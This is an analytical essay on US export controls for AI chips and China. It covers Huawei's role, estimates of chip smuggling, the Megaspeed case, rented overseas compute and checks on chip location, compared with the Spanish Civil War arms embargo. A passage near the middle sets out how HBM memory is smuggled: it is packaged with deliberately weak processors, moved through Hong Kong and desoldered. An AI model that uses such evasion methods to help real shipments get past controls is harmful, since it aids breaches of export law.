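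DeepSeek has been moving to Huawei chips all year. Huawei had its chips ready to run V4 within hours of the model's release. At the end of September, DeepSeek released Huawei versions of several of its programming tools. On 1 December it released the software it uses to run models on Huawei chips, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the relationship as a trade between a company with models that "cannot buy the compute it needs" and one with hardware but no leading AI laboratory to prove it on. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. The two companies are also working together on future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. Its *DeepSeek Bets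 Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang has told investors he expects Huawei's first training chips as early as this quarter.

Supporters of the controls answer that Huawei already has enough customers. In a second paper, IFP argues that Huawei cannot meet existing demand because controls on chipmaking equipment limit its output. IFP adds that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips anyway, for instance by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. Chinese officials had already done something similar with the H20 in 2025. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that H200 sales would give China more compute than its own factories would until 2028 or 2029.

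The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on selling finished chips to China increases demand for Huawei's chips, while the bans on memory and tools limit how many it can make. Those bans are currently the main constraint on Huawei's output, and Liang reportedly agrees, so extra demand can't raise production much this year or next. Huang's case is strongest on software, which improves with use even when chips are scarce. The controls may not deserve all the credit or blame, since Liang said he bought from Huawei to support a Chinese chip industry, and he might have wanted to do that anyway.

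The controls may also have changed what Huawei is trying to invent. Since it cannot print smaller transistors, it plans to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. American rules don't cover much of the equipment for joining the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first and does not plan to use it in an AI chip until 2030. Nvidia reportedly expects to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028, so Huawei could still be behind even if its plan fully succeeds.

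## How do chips reach forbidden buyers through intermediaries?

Chinese developers get access to restricted Nvidia chips in two main ways. One is diversion, in which a company outside China buys the chips and someone then moves them to China without a licence. The other is remote access, in which developers rent chips that stay in a data centre abroad. Remote access was mostly legal until November 2026.

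### How many chips smugglers have moved

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner (2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner does not name the source, but the figure is close to the median of 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Measured as compute, Epoch's median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is higher than the chip count because many of the chips were newer than the H100.

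Epoch combined two estimates of how many chips have been smuggled. One starts with chips that have gone missing outside China. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 of these, equivalent to some 282,000 H100s. Epoch lowered that total to allow for false accusations and for chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of the smuggling has been detected, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If investigators had found 100,000 chips, that range would put the true total anywhere from 125,000 to a million.

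The other calculation starts with the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal and some brokers talk to reporters. Epoch multiplied the number of brokers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which could be 200 or 12,000. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first calculation.

Earlier estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers claimed enough stock to imply that about 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Its estimate for all of 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure and got 378,000 chips for the two years. Epoch also used CNAS's assumptions about brokers, so the three estimates agree partly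 because they share the same guesses.

Nearly nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch's list of allegations comes from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed them on to brokers. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, although it also alleges that most of the front company's orders went there. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies the accusations. If both cases turned out to be much smaller than alleged, the result of Epoch's first calculation would be much lower.

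Customs records offer a separate check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. This gap would appear if exporters misdeclared servers in Malaysia and importers declared them correctly in China. It could also have innocent causes, since importing countries usually record where goods were made and exporting countries record where they are going next, but a more than sixfold difference is hard to explain that way. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, roughly a fifth of Epoch's median.

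The best-documented cases are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found from Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so it thinks the true numbers are almost certainly higher.

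### Megaspeed

Megaspeed buys chips, houses them in data centres and rents out access to them. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), its founders registered it in 2015 as 7Road International. By 2025 it was reportedly South-East Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, having brought in $4.6 billion worth.

Megaspeed's rise began just after Washington stopped Chinese companies from buying chips through their foreign subsidiaries in October 2023. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, relays the New York Times's account of what followed. Three weeks after the new rule, a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman and Megaspeed executive, transferred Megaspeed to a newly created Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.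 It had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. But it was a Singapore company on paper, so sellers could ship it chips without a licence. C4ADS found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Much of Megaspeed's money seems to have come from its main customer, the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found a financing link between the two through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Reuters then obtained internal Megaspeed records showing US$13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) covers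 contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so the total may count some of the same money more than once. It lists agreements for Blackwell systems and computing capacity through 2028, and billions of dollars in refundable deposits from Alibaba's Singapore unit.

None of this shows that anyone broke the rules. At the time, Alibaba could generally rent chips in Malaysia lawfully. Megaspeed is accused of secretly being a Chinese company, which would mean its suppliers needed licences, and of sending some of its chips on to China.

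The main evidence that chips went to China is that Megaspeed imported far more of them than Nvidia could find in its data centres. According to Bloomberg's reporting, quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's data centres found only about 86,000. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other roughly 50,000. Some may have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

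Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed went on importing Nvidia chips (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). McGuire suggests the chips may have come through Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the US trade blacklist, but American rules don't forbid selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

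The US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). The next day, Singapore's prime minister said that his country's own investigation would continue. *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company denies breaking export rules and says Huang has had no role there since that month. Singapore's government says she played down her role.

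### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, two days after House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers that build them into servers (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Asked why Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed, he said that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia see some of the boxes during inspections of its data centres. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying when he said earlier that Nvidia had no evidence of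 diversion. He replied that he had believed the statement.

Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is also carefully worded. He writes that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This does not address what Nvidia should have noticed, and the export rules count awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge. A careful seller would ask about a certified provider with almost no money and a week-old owner. However, Nvidia did inspect Megaspeed and stop selling to it, more than a year before the scandal became public.

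Senators also asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire calls the answers evasive. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator wants to see the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due before the same committee on 17 December.

### Renting chips abroad

Remote access to chips had no equivalent in 1936. Every weapon the Republic bought had to cross a sea or a frontier, where enemies could stop it. A Chinese engineer can train a model on chips in Malaysia and copy the finished model home as a file, so only data has to cross the border.

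Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models back to China. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report. In December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott said that Chinese developers were reportedly doing similar work remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

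Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, because those chips never enter China. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of how much foreign compute Chinese companies can use. Megaspeed's agreements with Alibaba suggest that the rented share may be large, but nobody has published a good total.

The November 2026 rule, which requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that rent heavily to Chinese companies, threatens this route. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to rented chips entirely. This is probably close to the worst case, since the rule doesn't switch off chips already running or cover smaller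 rentals, but it still shows how much Moonshot depends on rented compute.

### What smuggled chips cost

Epoch AI puts the black-market price in China at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and individual cases vary more widely. One broker resold $50 million worth of chips for $103 million, a markup of 106 per cent. Another resold $180 million worth for $230 million, a markup of 28 per cent, which is about what the Republic paid on its Polish arms. If State B in the earlier calculation had to pay double for its chips, it would gain 7.5 units a year instead of 15, and its stock would level off at about 38 units instead of 75.

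The prices and volumes of smuggled chips depend partly on what buyers can get legally. Smuggling became more attractive when Washington began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, and the Financial Times reported that over $1 billion in chips were smuggled into China in about three months. Black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the restriction in July, and licensed sales of the H200 might have the same effect.

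There is less evidence about what buyers lose without Nvidia's support. In one case, Nvidia insisted on sending staff to check a Chinese appliance maker's installation because the order was so large, at $120 million. A buyer who has to hide where the chips are can't easily accept that kind of help. The lack of support probably hurts smaller buyers most, since DeepSeek and other large developers already have engineers who can tune software for awkward hardware.

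Governments have intercepted very little. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit (about US$13 million) at Kuala Lumpur airport. The servers were listed as "computer components" in the paperwork, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October Malaysia announced that it had stopped another shipment, worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Both cargoes were bound for another Asian destination. Together they equal less than 1 per cent of the gap in the trade records for the previous two years. By comparison, Franco's navy stopped about 8 per cent of the Polish shipments to the Republic.

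### Prosecutions and company checks

Investigators are better at finding smugglers afterwards than at stopping shipments, because one arrest can expose a long series of earlier deliveries. Indictments and press reports have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes. In the autumn of 2026, American authorities arrested a California man whom they accuse of using false papers to send over $300 million in servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Popa, 2026, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*). Few of the large cases have been tested in court. One case, against a company called Hao Global, involved 1,776 chips and ended in a plea deal.

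More cases will probably follow. BIS blocked Supermicro's shipments to the alleged front company long before prosecutors made their accusations public, so other investigations may still be secret. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained and a real crackdown as almost impossible. Congress has since raised the agency's 2026 budget by 23 per cent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody should expect enforcement to stop all smuggling, and that the aim is to break up the large rings.

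Much of the checking therefore falls to the sellers. Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer and developed a system called Fleet Intelligence, which helps it locate its chips. Cloud providers in South-East Asia must join its monitoring programme to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But Megaspeed was a certified provider too. Nvidia also earns money from every sale it doesn't question, and McGuire sees the Megaspeed affair as a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. The London Committee had a similar weakness in 1936, when it relied on accused governments for evidence about themselves, whereas American prosecutors can at least demand a company's records.

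### Checking where the chips are

In October 2026 CSET published a study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the location checks that the Chip Security Act would require. They assessed whether in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks passed. All the other methods were not secure enough.

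A ping-based check measures how long a signal takes to travel from the chip to a trusted server and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that a chip was not in China, but not which building it was in.

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The team still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results, and it warns that ping-based checks have serious limitations. The checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

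Location checks would have let Nvidia or BIS look for Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors without asking to see inside the boxes. But the checks can't show who is using a chip. A processor in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company owned every model trained on it.

### Brokers, patrons and foreign data centres

Chip smuggling resembles the Republic's purchases through brokers much more than the Rebels' supply from Germany and Italy. A company in a permitted country gives a false or incomplete account of the final user, as dealers did when they bought Polish rifles supposedly for Uruguay. The goods pass through another country, and the buyer pays extra for the risk. No foreign government is sending China advanced chips as a matter of policy, and none seems able to. The Soviet Union could arm the Republic because it made its own tanks and aircraft, but no country outside the American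 controls makes chips as good as Nvidia's.

China's buyers have done better than the Republic's in some ways. Poland sold the Republic old rifles it was clearing out, while chip brokers sell chips still in production. Epoch estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the Blackwell generation, then Nvidia's newest. Chinese buyers can also deal openly once the chips are in China, a protection the Republic's agents lacked.

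Large foreign data centres fit the broker comparison less well. A Chinese company that signs a multi-year contract for computing in Malaysia gets a regular supply, as the Rebels did, at closer to the normal price and on modern chips that someone else maintains. The host country's cooperation also matters, as Portugal's did when it let German bombs cross its territory to the Rebels. Malaysia and Singapore have allowed the data centres. But unlike Portugal, which would not have acted against Franco's suppliers, Malaysia now seizes suspicious cargoes and Singapore is investigating Megaspeed.

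Data-centre operators differ from Franco's patrons, Germany and Italy, which gave him credit and carried the risk themselves. Alibaba's unit put up billions in deposits before it got its computing. A data-centre operator also has less to lose than Germany and Italy did if its customer fails.

The operator also depends on the country that wrote the chip controls. The United States can refuse a data centre its next generation of chips, whereas Britain and France had no control over the factories that made Franco's aircraft. Alibaba's agreements with Megaspeed run to 2028, and since November 2026 Megaspeed has needed a licence to receive any more of the chips those agreements depend on.

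## What does Spain predict for the two kinds of state, and where does the comparison fail?

Two Harvard scholars, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, devised the best-known method for testing a historical comparison and published it in *Thinking in Time* (1986), after studying decades of American policy mistakes. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises the steps. Before arguing about what to do, officials write down what they know, what is unclear and what they only presume. When somebody brings up a past case, they list its similarities to the present and its differences. May wanted more discussion if anyone could not name at least three of each. Officials also ask what new evidence would make them drop a presumption. NASA published a checklist version that also has them state the odds of each outcome.

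President Kennedy's advisers did much the same during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. They dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade because they learned little from them. They kept the comparison with Pearl Harbor because a surprise American air strike on Cuba would have looked morally like the Japanese attack, and that resemblance helped turn Kennedy against the strike.

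Most leaders choose analogies less carefully. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials used past wars when deciding on Vietnam in 1965. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, quotes his conclusion that decision-makers often choose an analogy for its "superficial similarities" to the present. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, adds that politicians favour events they lived through and often use history to justify a choice they have already made. One of his examples is Anthony Eden, who had defended the Spanish embargo as foreign secretary. As prime minister in 1956, Eden wrote to President Eisenhower comparing Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal with Hitler's first moves in the 1930s. Such appeals work at least a little, and The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* cites a study in which a historical analogy raised support for a foreign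 policy by about 7 per cent.

British and French leaders defended the Spanish embargo by analogy with the Russian civil war, in which both countries had intervened after 1918 and failed. Rehman quotes Neville Chamberlain writing in the spring of 1937 that "the Russian business after the war" showed democracies could not carry through such interventions.

To judge which likenesses and differences matter, one has to ask whether the result would have changed without each of them. Who got weapons in Spain depended heavily on having a supplier who kept delivering on credit, and little on how many governments joined the embargo, though that number is easy to compare with today's controls. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, similarly concludes that a precedent can inform policy even when the two technologies differ a great deal.

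### Spain and Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine has made the Spanish Civil War a popular comparison again. Rehman made the case for it in March 2026, arguing that both wars involved a long struggle of attrition, authoritarian governments testing their weapons and tactics, and democracies that feared a wider war. He concludes that armies should neither read too much into a foreign war nor dismiss it, that excessive caution towards aggressive governments brings a short peace but does great harm, and that a proxy war rarely stays in one region.

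Rehman also lists differences between the two wars. Western governments have sent Ukraine large quantities of arms and intelligence, European voters are less divided than they were in the 1930s, and Ukraine's army is better than the Republic's was. Unlike leaders today, those in 1936 did not have to fear nuclear war.

In *The Rain in Spain Falls Harder on Ukraine*, published in June, Mitchell (2026), a historian of Spain, argued against comparing the war in Ukraine to the Spanish Civil War. He thinks that "the flashiest analogies are often the most superficial", and he mainly objects to describing both wars as democracy against fascism. He points out that Vladimir Putin gambled on a quick collapse in Kyiv, while Franco moved slowly and secured the territory behind him. But he does take one lesson from Spain, that a long war need not favour the defender. The Rebels started the war and won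 it by attrition, which he says depends on "which side can sustain production, credit, and supply chains". He therefore suggests paying more attention to China's support for Russia than to Putin himself.

Some of Mitchell's history is questionable. He credits Britain with the Non-Intervention Agreement, though France proposed it. He also says Germany gave no hint of wanting repayment until 1940, though it took Spanish ore throughout the war. His point about supply doesn't depend on either claim.

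Western arms are the most important item on Rehman's list for judging whether outside supply decides a long war. No democracy apart from Mexico openly armed the Republic, while Ukraine has many patrons. Spain is therefore a poor guide to Ukraine's chances, because outside supply mattered most in Spain and the two wars differ on it. Rehman's complaint about delay holds up better. He argues that Western governments withheld tanks, fighters and long-range missiles for months or years, then sent them without triggering the escalation they had feared. The Republic also got some of its weapons too late to use them well. The two writers disagree about ideology, but their views on supply are compatible, and Spain's experience with supply could also be useful for thinking about chips.

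### Five predictions

The Spanish record suggests five predictions about a state under an embargo. Anyone making them now already knows how the chip controls have gone so far, so a match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast from 2022 would have been.

The Republic's gold helped to save Madrid but had nearly run out by the spring of 1938, which suggests that a reserve can keep a state competitive for a time but not permanently. The chip evidence supports this prediction. DeepSeek's stockpile let it build one competitive model, but by mid-2026 the company reportedly had far less compute than the American leaders.

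China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) resembles Spain's gold more closely than its chips do, because a chip can run for years but a memory stack is used up once it goes into a processor. Epoch expects the HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the American ban to run out this year, and the shortage is already raising chip prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Its rival Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent.

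Spain also suggests that regular supply beats a larger stock in a long contest. The Rebels began with little and received deliveries until the end. The simple calculation of stocks and flows gives the same answer for chips, but the prediction is still untested between countries. No country with a large stock of AI chips has lost all new supply, and the United States has both the largest stock and the largest flow. DeepSeek offers a hint at the company level, since its early stock of A100s mattered little by 2026 compared with new deliveries, but it is only one company and was never fully cut off. A better test would be a country that lost its supply for four or five years while a smaller buyer kept its own.

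The third prediction is that brokers charge more and deliver worse goods. Smuggled chips do sell in China for well above the normal price, but the evidence on quality is mixed. The Republic's brokers sold it old rifles, while chip smugglers often deliver current models.

Smuggled memory is much more like the rifles. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes one route into China, citing The Information. American rules ban the export of HBM by itself, but whether a package of memory and processor needs a licence depends on the processor's performance. A smuggler therefore designs processors too weak to be useful in a data centre. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and South-East Asia attach Samsung or SK Hynix memory to them, and the packages go to Hong Kong as ordinary processors. Couriers carry them across the border in luggage and car boots. Workshops then heat the packages until the solder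 softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away, though many of the memory stacks crack or warp.

A Shenzhen broker said that one unit of a recent type of HBM cost several hundred dollars a year ago and now costs about $4,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026), a translated trade report, also says that Chinese firms pay several times what international buyers pay. This evidence calls for some caution because the smuggling account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes or failure rates. Memory prices may also have risen for everyone, so the controls may not explain the whole increase.

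The difference in quality probably comes from how much handling the disguise requires. A smuggler can ship a finished server under a false label without opening it, but has to take a memory package apart.

Fourth, the Spanish case suggests that what an embargo leaves out matters as much as what it covers. Oil and lorries were legal, and the Rebels could hardly have fought without them. This prediction has the best support. The 2022 rule left out the H800, and American guidance let Chinese companies rent chips abroad until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security now says it wants its protections on remote access to match those on physical shipments, which implies that they did not match before.

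Memory is the closest equivalent to oil in the chip trade, because only a few companies make it well and Chinese chipmakers need it. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume and that Huawei does not name the source of what it ships. According to Stan's account, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship chip will run largely on South Korean memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Washington eventually added memory to its control list, whereas the governments of 1936 never added oil to theirs. But the controls did not cover memory attached to a weak processor, and smugglers were still using that gap in the autumn of 2026.

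The last prediction is that enforcement fails when it rests on parties who profit from breaches. In 1937 the German and Italian navies patrolled the Republic's coast while their governments armed Franco. The chip evidence partly supports this. Nvidia earned money from the sales to Megaspeed that it was supposed to check. But it eventually stopped those sales, and American prosecutors have powers over companies that nobody had over Germany or Italy.

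The November rule keeps some of the weakness. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that overseas data centres serving companies in China and similar countries must identify their end users, so the operators supply the evidence about customers who pay them rent. According to Stan, the exemption for American companies in the five listed countries also rests on monthly reports from the companies involved. But public criticism had some effect. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as something that could help the department answer its critics. Newspaper reports of Poland's arms sales seem to have had no similar effect on the London Committee.

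### The predictions applied to three cases

The table applies the predictions to a state with many chips and no new supply, a state with few chips and good intermediaries, and China, which has a stock of chips, intermediaries and its own factories.

| | Many chips, no new supply | Few chips, good intermediaries | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its reserve buys | About four years of demanding work, and longer for running models | Very little | About two years of memory, and longer for chips |
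| Stock against supply | Falls behind the smaller state in four or five years | Catches up slowly while its routes stay open | Keeps growing, but more slowly than the United States |
| Brokers' prices and goods | No brokers, by definition | Pays a large markup for mostly modern chips | Pays a markup for chips and far more for damaged memory |
| Items off the list | Downloaded models and better software | Rented compute below the licence threshold | Rented compute, chip-stacking tools, memory on weak processors |
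| Interested enforcers | No help once supply has really stopped | A great help, until a scandal | The same, but with much more attention from Washington |

No country today quite matches the first column. A state that did would lose ground to its rivals every year, but it could still download newer models and run them on its old chips, whereas the Republic could not turn its old aircraft into Messerschmitts. A government that mainly wants AI services for its own hospitals and offices might be content with this for many years. A government that wants to train the best models in the world would not be, and the Spanish precedent fits it better because the Republic also had to match an opponent who kept improving.

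The state with few chips and good intermediaries could end up like Croatia in the early 1990s, which had time and many sellers, or, if things go badly, like the Spanish Republic, which often depended on the French frontier. A buyer of chips is therefore probably better off with several routes than with one cheap route.

Small size also helps such a state. The November rule's threshold of about 760 H200s is tight for a leading Chinese developer, but a small arms-embargoed state might need only a few hundred chips. Unless other sanctions forbid it, its companies could rent that many without coming near the limit. Controls Washington designed with China in mind may be fairly loose for everyone else. This is one way they could spare the buyer with the smallest stock, the opposite of what happened in Spain.

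China's three sources of compute are closely connected, so they provide less insurance for one another than they seem to. Brokers supply Chinese factories as well as Chinese data centres. On Epoch's breakdown, about a third of Huawei's 2026 AI chips use foreign memory. If Downing is right that no Chinese maker has reached volume production of HBM, some of the chips that Epoch assumes use Chinese HBM may also depend on foreign memory, and the share could be as high as half. A crackdown on memory smuggling would therefore hurt Chinese chip production as well as the smugglers.

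Even so, Chinese chips are taking over the home market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate sales of AI servers there as Nvidia retreated. Their growing share reflects Nvidia's absence more than Chinese output, and they can dominate the market while leaving much of its demand unmet. By August buyers had taken all of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) found that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

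China is closer to the Republic than to the Nationalists. Like the Republic, it has money, pays brokers a premium, and has factories that do better with simpler products. But the Republic lost its industrial north in the second year of the war, and China is in no similar danger of losing its chip factories.

### The differences between the two embargoes

Several differences could overturn these predictions, and they don't all push the same way.

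Britain and France were not fighting in Spain, so their own arsenals did not affect the result, but the United States both writes the chip controls and competes with their main target. This mostly makes things worse for the target. Its stock of chips has to last against a rival that keeps buying freely, so a reserve helps it less than gold helped the Republic. The rivalry also gives Washington a motive for enforcement that London never had, which weakens the prediction about interested enforcers.

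One effect works in the other direction, because a rival can bargain over the controls it faces. Washington has already agreed to sell China the H200 for a fee. The November rule came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping during what Tang calls a fragile truce on trade. China may be able to trade something for looser rules, perhaps its critical minerals, while a small state has less to offer.

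Battle does not destroy chips, which favours the state with a large stock. The Republic lost tanks and rifles on the Ebro that it could not replace, while a data centre loses only the chips that wear out or that its owner retires. But in the calculation of stocks and flows, even chips that never failed soon amounted to little beside a rival's growing stock. Without battle losses, the state's capabilities therefore decline more slowly, but it still falls behind its rival.

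Compute can also be rented, which favours the state with few chips. The customer does not have to risk losing chips at sea, pay a smuggler or hide a building full of servers. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds important differences between governing physical and non-physical things. Chips are physical, so inspectors can at least count them, but they can't count copies of a trained model.

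Renting chips never adds to a state's stock. When the Republic's supply dried up, its army still had the rifles that had arrived, but a state that rents chips may have nothing left except the models it has already trained if its provider loses a licence. Renting therefore makes intermediaries cheaper and more useful while the rules allow it, but makes the loss more sudden when the rules change.

Washington tightened the chip controls in 2023, 2024 and 2026, whereas the only serious attempt to strengthen the Non-Intervention Agreement, the control plan of 1937, broke down within months. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access by statute, and the public has 60 days to comment on the November rule, so its terms may change again. Tighter rules put a state that relies on intermediaries at a disadvantage, because each known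 route may close.

It also weakens the prediction about items left off the list, though slowly. Nvidia could sell the H800 for about a year, and the gap for memory on weak processors has been open for nearly two. Buyers who expect a new rule hoard, as Chinese firms did with memory in 2024, so frequent tightening makes a stockpile more valuable. The rules can also loosen, as they did for the H20 and the H200, and a state that spent heavily on smuggled chips might then regret the expense.

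The war in Spain ended when one side could no longer fight, while a contest over AI has no fixed end date. A long enough contest favours regular supply and domestic factories, since any stockpile eventually becomes obsolete. The extra time helps China most, because Huawei can lag until 2030 and keep trying afterwards, whereas the Republic's factories had less than three years and lost much of their capacity in that time.

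The second prediction would fail if leading in compute during a particular year or two gave a state an advantage that others could not reverse, because the stock a state held at that moment would then count for more than the deliveries it expected later. The value of the extra time a reserve provides also depends on what happens before the reserve runs out. The Republic's leaders had been holding out for a general European war, but it began five months after they had lost.
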